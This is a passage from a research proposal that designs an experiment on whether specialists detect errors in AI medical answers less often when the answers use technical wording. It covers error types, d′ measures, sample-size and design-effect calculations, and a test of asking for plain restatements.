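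Beforehand, other kidney specialists would check that the two versions in each pair make the same claim with the same detail and certainty. In the spironolactone example, the plain version could not explain what the drug does unless the technical version did too. The specialists would also confirm that the correct answers are beyond reasonable dispute. One of the true texts that Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used, about soaking the feet in warm water to reduce fever, rests on limited evidence, so a doctor who objected to it would not clearly be raising a false alarm.

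The wrong answers would contain four types of error:

- a near-neighbour term, such as "hyperkalaemia" for "hypokalaemia"
- a wrong number, such as a dose ten times too high
- an omission, such as leaving out an essential blood test
- a mistaken premise that the answer takes over from the question

Language models make all of these mistakes. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested a system's answers about scientific papers, it expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction". In another answer, it reported differences of up to 16%, but the paper gave a range of 1% to 14%. It also described how a microphone array was tested but left out the main test. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, Gemini accepted a question's false premise and listed the outcomes of a Brussels summit on AI and democracy that never took place.

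Comparing these types of error would help explain any effect of register. A dose looks the same in a technical answer and a plain one, so if specialists miss more wrong doses in technical answers, the register has probably made them less careful in general. If they miss more near-neighbour terms but not more wrong doses, the cause is more likely that the technical words resemble each other.

The experiment would also vary how common errors are, because Bottoms and colleagues found that people catch errors better when errors are more common. Half of the readers could get ten wrong answers among 20, and the other half ten among 50. Even the lower rate, 20%, is unrealistically high, but at 2% each reader would have to read 500 answers to see ten wrong ones.

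### Flags, confidence and unaided judgments

For each answer, readers would say whether anything important was wrong or missing, and mark or describe it. Without the marks or descriptions, researchers would count an objection to a harmless phrase as a detected error. Readers can also notice a problem without identifying it. In the answer about the microphone array, a domain expert recognised that the system had confused the order of the tests, while a model developer noted only that details were missing.

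Readers would also rate their confidence, which would let researchers calculate d′ at several cut-offs and check its assumption that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width. Reading time, adjusted for length, would show whether specialists read technical answers faster. At the end, readers would rate how easy each style was to read and how much it sounded like a colleague, since either could make specialists miss more errors.

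Unaided judgments would show how often specialists make the same mistakes without seeing an AI answer. Researchers can collect them by having the same people judge each case twice, as in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), where radiologists read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. With text, a reader might remember the question or repeat an error from their earlier answer. Having each reader answer some questions unaided and see AI answers to others, with the questions assigned at random, would be safer.

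Reading prepared answers is less natural than asking a chatbot questions. Anderl and colleagues, whose participants watched someone else's chat, argue that a conversational format should have a stronger effect in real interaction. The experiment might likewise underestimate how much specialists trust a chatbot that answers them like a colleague.

### How many specialists the experiment needs

The calculation is simplest if each specialist sees only one register. Suppose specialists catch 70% of errors in plain answers and 60% in technical ones. The number of judgments of wrong answers needed for each register is about:

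n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, 0.70 and 0.60. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). The result is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 judgments per register.

This would be enough if every judgment came from a different person. But a careful specialist tends to catch more errors throughout, so ten judgments from one person contain less information than one judgment from each of ten people. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, give the correction, called the design effect:

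design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here, m is the number of wrong answers each specialist judges and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. If specialists judge ten wrong answers each and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The experiment then needs about 670 judgments per register, or 68 specialists in each group and 136 in all.

The correlation is a guess, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* assumes 0.2 in an example with ten electrodes per patient, which gives a design effect of 2.8. With that value, the register experiment would need 99 specialists per group. Giving each specialist more answers has a limited effect. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the wrong answers from ten to 20 lowers the number of specialists from 68 to 52 per group.

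Most of the experiments with experts were much smaller. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had ten scientists, Dratsch and colleagues 27 radiologists, and the Lahore trial 44 physicians. Kim and colleagues collected 360 readings of brain scans, but from only nine radiologists. Recruiting 136 specialists would be difficult but feasible, since more than 100 lawyers took part in the legalese experiment.

A within-reader design, in which every specialist reads both registers, would need about 64 specialists in total instead of 136, with five wrong answers in each register. Some specialists catch fewer errors than others in both registers, so comparing each specialist's results across registers largely cancels out these differences. The reduction would be smaller if register affected some specialists much more than others.

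Specialists would notice the two styles and might guess the purpose of the experiment. An obvious error in a plain answer could also make them more suspicious of the next technical answer. Researchers could present each register in its own block, randomize the order of the blocks, and check whether the first block alone shows the same pattern.

These numbers are enough to detect a fall in the hit rate, but not to establish its cause. If false alarms stay at 10%, the fall from 70% to 60% lowers d′ by only 0.27. Suppose each specialist also judges 40 correct answers, with the same correlation of 0.1. Detecting the change in d′ with 80% power would require roughly 93 specialists in the within-reader design, or 145 per group if each specialist sees only one register.

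To detect a ten-point difference between the effects of register on kidney specialists and on rheumatologists, the within-reader design needs about 128 of each, twice as many as for the basic effect. The experiment also needs a large bank of answers, so that a few odd ones can't produce the result. Väth and colleagues used 18 psychological findings and a statistical model that allowed for differences between findings as well as between readers. They planned for 1,000 participants but got usable ratings from only 430, so recruiting busy specialists is likely to be slow.

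### Which results would support which explanation

Suppose the specialists catch 70% of errors in plain answers and object to 10% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.81. If they catch 60% in technical answers and still object to 10% of correct ones, d′ falls to 1.53. That drop would support the hypothesis that experts have more trouble detecting errors when the register matches their own.

If false alarms also fall, from 10% to 6%, d′ stays at 1.81 and only the criterion changes. A higher d′ for technical answers would support the rival hypothesis.

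Comparing the specialists with the rheumatologists would help explain these results. If precise terms help specialists because they know what the terms imply, those terms should help rheumatologists less. If both groups miss more errors in the technical answers and read them more slowly, the answers may just be more complex. If specialists miss more errors but don't read faster or find the text easier, trust in a colleague's voice would be a better explanation than ease of reading.

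A difference between the registers wouldn't show which one had changed the readers' scrutiny. *From complexity to clarity* reviews evidence that people generally prefer simple words and think scientists who use them are more intelligent. Plain language could therefore lower scrutiny too, and if both registers lowered it equally, the experiment would find no difference. For comparison, some readers could get the same claims as a bare list, although the list would differ in format as well as register.

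Finding no difference would not rule out a small effect. To detect a fall from 70% to 65%, the experiment would need about 261 specialists per group, or 248 in the within-reader design.

### Asking for a plain restatement

If technical wording does hide errors, a specialist could ask the model to restate its answer in plain language before deciding whether to trust it. To test whether this helps, researchers would randomly assign specialists to three groups and give every group answers in the specialists' own register. One group would judge the answers immediately, another would first request and read a plain restatement, and the third would first reread the original. The third group is necessary because a second reading might help whatever the wording.

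Researchers should decide who requests a restatement, because specialists who ask for one unprompted may already be suspicious. They could separately record how often specialists ask when free to choose, since a safeguard that people rarely use would do little good in a busy clinic.

Plain restatements can help patients understand medical reports. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, participants answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly after reading ChatGPT's simplified reports and 62% after reading the originals. The gain was large for MRI reports, from 54% to 80%, but not statistically reliable for pathology reports. This doesn't show that restatement would help doctors find errors, because doctors mostly understand the original already, and a reader can understand a wrong statement and still believe it.

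Restatement could backfire, since repetition makes statements more believable. A restatement such as "Start the water tablet spironolactone to bring down the high potassium" repeats the error without making it easier to see. The model might also correct the mistake in its restatement without flagging the change. A specialist who compared the two versions would notice the conflict, but one who relied on the restatement could approve an original that was still wrong. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers judged code less accurately when its plain-language comment didn't match it exactly.

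Independent specialists would therefore classify each restatement by whether it exposes the error, repeats it, removes it or adds a new one. The safeguard would be worth using if specialists who read restatements caught more errors than those who reread the original, without a similar rise in false alarms. If restatements help only when they spell out a drug's effect, specialists would do better to ask "what does this drug do to potassium?" than to ask for plainer language.
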